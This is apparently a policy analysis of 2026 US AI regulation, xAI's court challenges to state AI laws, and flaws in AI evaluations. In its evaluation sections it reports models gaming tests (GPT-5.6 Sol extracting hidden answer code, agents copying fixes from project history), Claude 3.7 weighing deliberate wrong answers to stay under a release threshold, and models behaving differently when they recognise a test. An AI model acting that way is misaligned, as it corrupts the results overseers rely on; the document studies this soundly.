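In his June essay, Amodei had already called for more than transparency. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration that would require technical testing and could block or reverse a release that threatened public safety.

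By October, Anthropic was privately circulating a weaker bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the main terms, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill. On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for legislation that differ from the draft on nearly every point critics had attacked. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the passages on testing and blocking, and *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026) covers state law and liability.

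| | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | "Unacceptable risk to the public", or abilities that have outgrown the safeguards |
| Who decides | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The government, through a "well-defined administrative process" |
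| What can be blocked | Release or use | Release, internal deployment and training |
| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Allowed to be stricter than federal law |

The word "imminent" in the draft would have made it very hard to act on a capability test. An uplift trial can show that a model raises a novice's chance of planning a biological attack, but not that anyone is about to carry one out. The damage figure would also have let a model stay on sale if it was likely to cause $600 million in damage and no injuries. Stanciuc notes that the numbers match those in California's AI laws, but SB 53 uses them for a different purpose, to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on.

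Hashim adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin and Hashim both think the draft might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, partly because it would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

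Anthropic's experience in June is an obvious explanation. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would presumably have needed a court order to withdraw Fable 5 and would have had to explain its evidence to a judge. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concludes that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Anthropic had just lost two models for reasons it never received in writing, so it had good grounds for wanting a hearing. But it could have asked for one without also requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe, as Amodei's essay does.

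Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape their developer's control, and automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). But within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

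The November essay may outline that revision, but it leaves out the definitions a law would need. The law could set a low threshold for "unacceptable risk" or one very close to the $1 billion test. Until Anthropic circulates a new text, the October draft remains the only detailed evidence of what it asks for in private.

Other critics think even the essay is too weak. Representative Greg Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

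### Do strict rules protect large developers?

Critics close to the White House say that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. If testing and audits cost $20 million per model, a developer earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would spend about 0.03 per cent of a year's revenue on them, while a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4 per cent. The larger developer has this advantage whether or not anyone intended it, unless the law exempts the smaller company.

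The first thing to check in a bill is therefore which developers it covers. Anthropic's October draft counted any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. Sacks wrote that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He added that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, includes the claim that training today's frontier models takes about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the draft's threshold. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26.

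Sacks has an interest in this, since venture capitalists own shares in startups, but his objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If the figure of 10^27 is roughly right, the draft covered many models well behind the frontier, and more would exceed the limit as computing became cheaper. Amodei replied in November that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", which still leaves room for some burden on smaller ones. Anthropic could settle most of this argument by accepting a higher limit that rises with the frontier, or a revenue test like California's.

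Competition from China also raises suspicion about American companies' motives. Many of the best open models are Chinese and cost far less to use. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it "very suspicious timing" that American companies want to slow frontier AI development just as these models undercut them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both made these comments in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, and both also believe the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

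Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for domestic rules and for three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He argues that American companies can be careful only if China can't overtake them in the meantime. The argument is coherent, but the policy would also weaken Anthropic's cheapest rivals.

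NDTV reports that OpenAI wants a national law to cover only the few developers with the strongest models and to leave open models unrestricted. That exemption is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other request, that the rules depend on what a model can do. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If so, an ability dangerous enough to hold back a closed model would be available in an open one a few months later. A law that exempted open models would only delay the danger, but including them would restrict the closed models' cheaper competitors. Since any effective rule eventually affects those competitors, the effect alone can't show that a developer supports the rule for commercial reasons.

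Self-interest can also take a less sinister form. A delay hurts a company less when its rivals have to wait too, so a company that already intends to be careful gains from rules that require the same care of everyone. Amodei comes close to saying this when he argues that the "defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk. Such a company would want strict rules for its peers but would have little reason to extend them to startups, whereas a company seeking protection from cheaper rivals would want the rules to cover even the smallest companies.

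Whether a rule protects the developer asking for it also depends on whom it would slow down most. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply when a significantly more capable model could be used to improve its successors, so it would hold back whoever is ahead and let others catch up. That is an odd choice for a market leader trying to keep out competitors, though a leader worried about one fast-moving rival might still like it. He would also keep companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules, so complying would not protect a large developer from liability. The charge of self-protection fits the 10^25 limit and the export controls better.

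The timing of the companies' calls is weaker evidence than Loke suggests, because the calls also followed a summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. A better test is whether a developer keeps supporting a strict rule once it is likely to pass. So far, developers have risked little by offering that support. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress enacted. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, so there will soon be real bills to amend. The amendments that OpenAI and Anthropic then request on coverage, blocking powers and state law will be better evidence of what they want than their essays and policy statements.

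## When do developers sue, and what do they argue?

Developers that can't stop a law in the legislature can still challenge it in court. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, has challenged two state laws. On 29 December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. On 9 April 2026 it sued Colorado over SB 24-205, a law against discrimination by AI systems. Courts could apply the constitutional arguments in these suits to laws that make developers publish safety frameworks and test results. Neither of the challenged laws sets a safety threshold for releasing a model, though, and neither suit contests a test result or an evaluator's finding.

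### The California case

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, three days after xAI sued. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but not the data itself. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, whether the developer paid for them, and when it collected them. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

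xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that halts enforcement while a case continues. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out, that is not a ruling that the law is constitutional. xAI then appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

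*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish summaries remained in force.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing. xAI has also published one, but it names only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data. So the dispute is partly about how much more detail California could demand later.

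### The right not to speak

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. xAI says California violates it by making the company describe how it builds its chatbot, Grok. In a brief filed in a separate case about drug prices, xAI argued more generally that silence can matter to a business even more than speech, because describing its methods would help its rivals (*Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner*, 2026).

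Whether xAI wins depends largely on how closely the court examines the law. The table applies the three main levels of review used by American courts to one of AB 2013's requirements, that developers name the sources of their training data. The last column is a rough forecast.

| Level of review | Who favours it | What California would have to show | Would the duty survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | xAI | A compelling interest, and no less intrusive way to serve it | Probably not, since companies could report their sources to a regulator in confidence |
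| Intermediate scrutiny | Judge Bernal applied it | A substantial interest that the duty really advances, without demanding much more than necessary | Probably, if there is evidence that the information helps users |
| Rational-basis review | California and its supporters | A reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose | Almost certainly |

When a law requires companies to state facts about their products, courts use a version of rational-basis review from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertisements. Under this version, the requirement also must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

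The lower levels of scrutiny apply to commercial speech, so the two sides dispute what counts as commercial speech. xAI defines it as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, such as an advertisement, and says the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only to correct misleading advertisements. AB 2013 applies even to companies that don't advertise.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups. It replies that the narrow definition comes from cases about advertising, and that ingredient lists and warnings about drug interactions would be threatened if the definition were applied to compulsory disclosures. Legislatures require such disclosures because few companies would volunteer unwelcome facts about a product. The group also notes that xAI's lawyer compared training data to ingredients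 when arguing that the data was a trade secret. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) likewise favours relaxed review for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

xAI's best reply is that this reasoning has no obvious limit. Consumers would like to know how Rolex chooses its customers, or how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work, and a state could call either one useful product information. Judge Forrest's question at the hearing raised the same problem.

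But nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit had limited disclosure duties in a case about two California climate laws, as National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* explains. The court treated reporting emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy as commercial speech, so it applied intermediate scrutiny and let that duty stand. It considered emissions by suppliers and customers too remote from the company's own business for reporting them to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny and found that duty probably unconstitutional. The duty to report climate-related financial risk also failed strict scrutiny, because such reports require predictions and subjective judgements.

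This makes xAI's warning about limitless disclosure less convincing than it was when the company filed its brief in March. It also helps California, because most of AB 2013 concerns facts about a developer's own product. But the climate decision was 2–1, and the dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions duties entirely, reasoning that such data doesn't become commercial speech just because investors find it useful.

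### Trade secrets and vague terms

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation. A trade secret counts as property for this purpose, and publishing it destroys its value. In the complaint, which National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026) quotes, xAI says AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models. California answers that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

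Judge Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too general because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. A better-documented claim could still succeed, especially for older systems, because developers who released models in 2022 or 2023 had no notice that California would later make them describe the data.

In the drug-price case, the Ninth Circuit decided that manufacturers could not reasonably expect their secrets to stay secret, because they work in a highly regulated industry. xAI objects that, under this rule, a state could force any company in a regulated industry to reveal its secrets. AI developers have a better argument on this point than drug companies do because they were lightly regulated when they built their early systems, but that argument gets weaker as more AI laws pass.

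xAI also says AB 2013 is too vague. Due process requires a law to tell people clearly enough what they must do, and xAI argues that AB 2013 does not. In its request for an injunction, xAI attacked the law on its face on this ground but raised the speech and property claims only as applied to itself. A win on vagueness could therefore bring down AB 2013 for every developer, while a win on speech would formally protect only xAI. Yet the speech ruling would be the greater threat to other laws, because its reasoning could apply to almost any compulsory disclosure.

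### The Colorado case

Colorado's law covers AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. Developers must use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by these systems and disclose how they evaluate and reduce it. Businesses that use the systems must carry out annual impact assessments. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026).

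xAI's speech argument goes further in Colorado than in California. The company objects to the disclosures and also argues that Grok's answers, and the training choices behind them, are its own protected expression. It says in its complaint, quoted in the National Law Review, that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model" to suit Colorado's views on fairness.

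If courts accepted this argument, a developer could also raise it against a law that required a model to refuse certain requests. A requirement to refuse help with biological weapons might survive even strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is as compelling an interest as a state can have. Requirements aimed at less serious harms would be harder to defend.

xAI makes three other claims against Colorado:

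- Interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not burden that trade excessively. xAI has no offices in Colorado, but says the law applies to any system that affects even one resident and might force it to retrain its models for the whole country.
- Vagueness. xAI says the law doesn't adequately define terms such as "algorithmic discrimination", "high-risk" system and "reasonable care". The statute does define the first two, so the complaint about those is that the definitions leave too much to the attorney general.
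- Equal protection. The Fourteenth Amendment limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. Colorado exempts AI systems that companies use to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, and xAI says this exemption writes racial classifications into law without a strong enough justification.

The commerce argument could matter more against a law that holds back releases than against one that requires disclosure. A company can post a document for Californians with little effect on people elsewhere. But if one state forbade a model's release, the developer would have to block that state's residents or delay the release everywhere. The early version of New York's RAISE Act, which banned some releases, would have been more vulnerable to this challenge than the final one.

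Vagueness is probably a weaker objection to frontier safety laws. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by the number of casualties and the dollar amount of damage, and developers write the frameworks that the law requires them to follow.

On 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, using only the equal-protection argument. It claimed that Colorado in effect compels discrimination, because a company that can be liable for unequal statistics alone will adjust its model by race or sex to even them out. It also claimed that the exemption for diversity authorises discrimination directly. Colorado could reply that the exemption lets companies widen their applicant pool but doesn't require them to, though this wouldn't address the first claim. Neither claim is very relevant to tests for biological or cyber risks.

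The court allowed the department to join. At the start of May 2026, no injunction was in place and the law was due to take effect on 30 June. A proposed amendment was already public, so the law may have changed since.

### The Justice Department's task force

The department's intervention fits a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 called for an AI Litigation Task Force within the department whose only job is to challenge those laws, and Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January 2026. The task force can argue that state laws burden interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override them, or that they are otherwise unlawful.

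Mondaq reported before mid-March that the task force had not yet sued anyone, partly because the Commerce Department first had to identify the state laws it considered "onerous". The order named only Colorado's law, but Mondaq said it could also affect laws including SB 53, AB 2013 and the RAISE Act. The order also directed Commerce to look for laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment, and xAI makes the same First Amendment argument against California.

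Federal support makes it easier for a developer to sue a state. In June, Anthropic would instead have had to sue the federal government to contest the order against its two models, and it needed that government's goodwill for later releases. This could help explain why xAI went to court and Anthropic didn't, though three decisions by two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

### How a ruling could reach safety tests

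Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. For example, if a court struck down SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework, a developer could withdraw its framework, and the state could no longer hold it to that framework when a model failed a test.

The Ninth Circuit's climate decision suggests that a court could uphold a duty to publish test scores but strike down a duty to interpret them. A developer that reports that sixteen of forty novices completed a planning task with its model's help is stating a fact about its own product, much like a company reporting its own emissions. Explaining how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe requires a prediction, which is closer to the climate-risk reports that failed. Yet outsiders often need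 that interpretation to judge whether a release is safe.

States would have good counterarguments. Preventing mass casualties is a stronger interest than helping people compare chatbots, so a law requiring safety reports might survive a level of review that a law requiring training-data summaries would fail. xAI also concedes in its brief that "health and safety warnings" may qualify for the relaxed *Zauderer* test because of their long history. But a warning is usually a sentence or two, and courts might not treat a long risk assessment the same way.

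A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts only in the western states, so it would not directly decide challenges to the New York or Illinois laws. A Supreme Court ruling would apply nationwide, and the case over Oregon's drug-price law could produce one. The Ninth Circuit upheld that law in August 2025, treating drug-price reports as commercial speech, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. The manufacturers then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, their petition raises both of xAI's main issues, the level of scrutiny for product disclosures and the protection of trade secrets.

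On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court invited the federal government to give its views before the Court decides whether to take the case. Morgan (2026) writes in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the Court does this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term. The invitation gives an administration that opposes many state AI laws a chance to influence the rules for compulsory disclosure, though it doesn't show which side the Court favours.

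The Legal Advocates argue in their brief that AB 2013 would still stand without the Oregon ruling, because older Ninth Circuit decisions support it. That is right only if the Supreme Court leaves those decisions alone, and they would fall too if it confined *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements, as xAI wants. Benjamin Rashkovich, a lawyer on the brief and so not a neutral observer, expects the courts to favour California. The judges' questions in November also suggested that outcome.

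### Delay and amendment without a win

A company can gain from a lawsuit even if it eventually loses, because an injunction can delay its obligations while the case continues. In the climate litigation, business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce challenged SB 261, California's law on climate-risk reports. On 18 November 2025, before the first reporting deadline of 1 January 2026, the Ninth Circuit halted enforcement while it considered the appeal (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*, 2025).

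Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025) notes that the court issued the injunction without an opinion, so nobody could tell whether it thought the challengers would win. The court gave its reasons only in its November 2026 decision, more than ten months after the reporting deadline. The challengers won on SB 261, but even if they had lost, companies would have avoided ten months of reporting.

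A similar halt would matter more in AI, because models change so quickly. If a court suspended SB 53 for ten months, a developer that released a frontier model every two months could skip about five safety reports. Rashkovich told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably".

Developers would gain the most financially from challenging a law that can delay releases. In the earlier example, the rule cost the hypothetical developer $2.25 billion a year. If a lawsuit costs $120 million in fees and lost trust, a just over 5 per cent chance of suspending the rule for a year would be enough to justify suing, even if the developer was certain to lose in the end.

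Judges consider the strength of a case before they grant an injunction, which limits this strategy. xAI did not get an injunction in California, so its first suit had caused no delay by the end of November.

A suit can also persuade legislators to change a law. They may think it safer to rewrite a disputed definition than to spend years defending it, and an amendment that removes the challenged provision can end the case without a ruling. xAI's suit may have made an amendment in Colorado more urgent, but the state had already begun changing its law. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and a working group convened by the governor published its proposed amendment on 17 March, about three weeks before xAI filed its complaint.

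## How can justified criticism of an evaluation be told from self-serving criticism?

Neither of xAI's lawsuits disputes a test result. A developer that does dispute one may well have a point, because even widely used evaluations contain serious errors.

### Errors in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault and has to change the code. Hidden tests, usually from the programmer who originally fixed the fault, check the change. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as a checked version of an older benchmark and linked this kind of task to the "Medium" level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework.

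In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a model failed if it solved the problem but gave the function a different name.

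The flawed problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the full set. OpenAI picked problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the rest. Choosing problems this way mostly turns up errors that make models look worse than they are. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that make models look better than they are. They wrote stricter tests and found that about one in five of the accepted solutions from the top 30 coding agents were wrong. The best score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

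OpenAI did report one flaw that inflates models' scores. Every frontier model it tested, including its own GPT-5.2, could reproduce details of some test problems or their original solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Less than five months later it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of all the public tasks), while engineers counted 249 (34.1 per cent). Both counts exclude any broken tasks the filter missed.

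OpenAI had something to gain from this finding. Its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking, and Codex's score there rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI announced the audit as it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

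Other researchers have nonetheless found similar faults. In May the startup Datacurve randomly selected 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and had an AI judge assess the agents' solutions. VentureBeat reports that the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions 24 per cent of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5 per cent. Two Claude models had copied the answer from the project's history in more than 12 per cent of the attempts reviewed. Datacurve makes DeepSWE, so it too had an interest in the findings.

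In a university study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two AI models whether each task's tests require details that the task never states, and flagged a task only if both answered yes. They flagged 23 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35 per cent of public SWE-bench Pro tasks. Among tasks of known quality, the method caught 89 per cent of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones.

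They then had an AI model loosen the flagged tests on SWE-bench Verified, and 61 per cent of the solutions that had failed those tests now passed. Some of these solutions may still be wrong. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of failed solutions also passed.

Whom a criticism helps depends on what the score is used for. Neither benchmark held up a release, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to want high scores. A developer trying to stay below a danger threshold would want low ones. If a test rejects correct solutions, the model is more capable than its score suggests. Pointing this out helps the developer advertise the model but makes it harder to argue in a safety review that the model is below the threshold.

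Aggarwal and Hu estimate that loosening strict tests would raise scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 12 percentage points, while stricter tests by Yu and colleagues lowered the best score by 16.6 points. A developer could therefore raise or lower its result substantially by reporting only one kind of error, without saying anything false.

### How a scoring rule can move a result

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

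| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds three times and fails three times without cheating, and it reaches the right answer by cheating in the other four attempts. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester drops those four attempts, and 70 per cent if they count as successes.

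Each rule is defensible. A model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, but it might have been able to do it without copying, and finding the answer can itself take skill. Dropping the attempts avoids having to judge what they show, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

If a safety framework set a threshold at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. The standard rule also makes the model look unremarkable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the resulting 11.3 hours is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR chose this rule before it tested the model, so it can't be accused of choosing the rule to get a particular result. A developer that argued for one of the rules after seeing all three values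 would be choosing a result, however good its argument.

METR considers none of the three values robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on confidential information.

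### Why a reassuring result proves less than an alarming one

When a model completes a dangerous task in a test, that shows it is capable of the task. Failure is much weaker evidence that it is incapable, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

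Small samples add to the problem. Suppose testers make 50 attempts at an attack and none succeeds. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, this would still happen about 8 per cent of the time, so the test can't rule out that success rate at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

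A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant with a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant inserted a security flaw in 1 per cent of tasks at random, 1,000 clean tests would cut that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it could always tell a test from real use and misbehaved only in real use, the same tests would leave the chance at 50 per cent.

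There are early signs of this ability. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which Claude 3.7 recognises a test and considers answering biology questions wrong on purpose, to stay below a score that would prevent its release, but then submits correct answers.

A critic can almost always say truthfully that a reassuring test might have missed something. A developer facing an alarming result usually has to argue that the model's ability makes little difference outside the test. Anthropic argued this about Fable 5, saying that weaker models could find the same software flaws. This argument can be right, but it depends on facts that the original test didn't measure, such as what attackers can already do without the model.

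### How uncertainty becomes a strategy

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Anton Leicht argues that evaluations are politically fragile, partly because people can read the same finding in opposite ways. Most findings have the form "the model did x under conditions y". People who already worry about AI focus on x, while sceptics focus on y and reply that the testers asked the model to misbehave. Leicht thinks this makes it hard to agree on any threshold.

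Leicht also thinks evaluators have their own conflicts of interest. Many prominent ones share funders with the groups that lobby for compulsory evaluation. Dan Hendrycks, for example, was involved in drafting California's SB 1047 and in the evaluation company Gray Swan. Leicht believes this reduced political support for the bill, even though the conflict was eventually resolved. Frightening results also get more attention than modest ones, and developers can use them to advertise how capable a model is. So a developer that questions an evaluator's motives may be raising a relevant concern.

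Leicht's last concern is that people will get used to alarming results that have no consequences. If a developer releases a model despite a warning and no harm follows, opponents of regulation can cite that case when the next warning comes. He suggests that someone should turn each set of results into a clear recommendation, which could be as strong as not releasing the model. Leicht was writing when OpenAI's o1 was a current model. Since then, developers have sometimes acted on bad results, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

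Companies in other fields have exploited scientific uncertainty for decades. *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), by David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the US workplace safety agency, takes its title from the line "doubt is our product" in a 1969 tobacco company memo. Michaels describes how makers of tobacco, asbestos and other hazardous products hired consultants to reanalyse unfavourable studies. The consultants could make a link with disease look weaker by changing the assumptions, and the companies then called for more research before any regulation.

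An honest scientist might have raised many of the same points, since every study of this kind has gaps. The companies gained because their products stayed on sale while the argument continued. Similarly, an AI developer gains from prolonging a dispute if it can release its model in the meantime, but wants a quick answer if the release has to wait.

### Five checks

Outsiders can rarely establish why a company objected, but they can ask five questions about the objection:

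1. Did the critic raise it before knowing the result? If so, the critic can't have chosen it for its effect. A late objection may still be valid, because some faults only become visible once people use a test.
2. Does the critic apply it to favourable results too? In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic criticised safety tests that measure only how often a model refuses a request. Business Standard gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would score well while failing people who need help. Anthropic's proposed alternative fails a model that gives one inappropriate answer at any point in a simulated conversation, so it could easily lower the company's own scores.
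3. Are the data open, so that others can look for mistakes in the objection itself?
4. Has an outsider reproduced the finding behind it?
5. Does the critic offer a better test? A critic that only wants to get rid of a result has little reason to build a replacement.

The table applies these checks to OpenAI's two audits, to Anthropic's objections over Fable 5, and to Anthropic's May 2025 decision to narrow its standard for protecting model weights from theft.

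| Check | SWE-bench Verified audit | SWE-bench Pro audit | Fable 5 objections | Narrower theft standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised before the result? | No, after 18 months of use | No, after a poor score for Codex | Partly; Anthropic says it warned at launch that jailbreaks were likely | Cannot be determined |
| Applied to favourable results? | Yes, it also covers memorised answers | Yes, it also covers tests that are too easy | Partly; Anthropic admits testers may have missed a universal jailbreak | Cannot be determined |
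| Data open? | Tasks yes; whether every verdict is public cannot be determined | Tasks yes; whether every verdict is public cannot be determined | No; the Amazon report does not appear to be public | Policy text yes, reason for the timing no |
| Reproduced by an outsider? | Largely | Largely | No published replication known | Cannot be determined |
| Better test offered? | Yes, but it also had serious faults | No, only a call for new ones | Yes, a draft scale for jailbreaks | None known |

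OpenAI's audits do well on every criterion except timing and, for SWE-bench Pro, offering a replacement. The criticism looks justified even though OpenAI benefited from it. The exact percentages are less certain, because Aggarwal and Hu looked for only one kind of fault, and similar totals don't prove that they and OpenAI flagged the same tasks.

The Fable 5 case is harder to judge because the two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks wrote on X the day after the order that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had then acted "reluctantly". Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding in its statement on the day of the order.

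If Sacks is right, Anthropic considered the finding unimportant before it faced a shutdown, and it may have been correct. Outsiders could better judge whether the finding mattered if an independent laboratory repeated Anthropic's test of the exploit code on eight other models.

Most answers are missing for the theft standard. Anthropic could have supplied one by publishing the date when staff first proposed the change. An early date would have shown that the idea didn't come from a security team about to miss its deadline.

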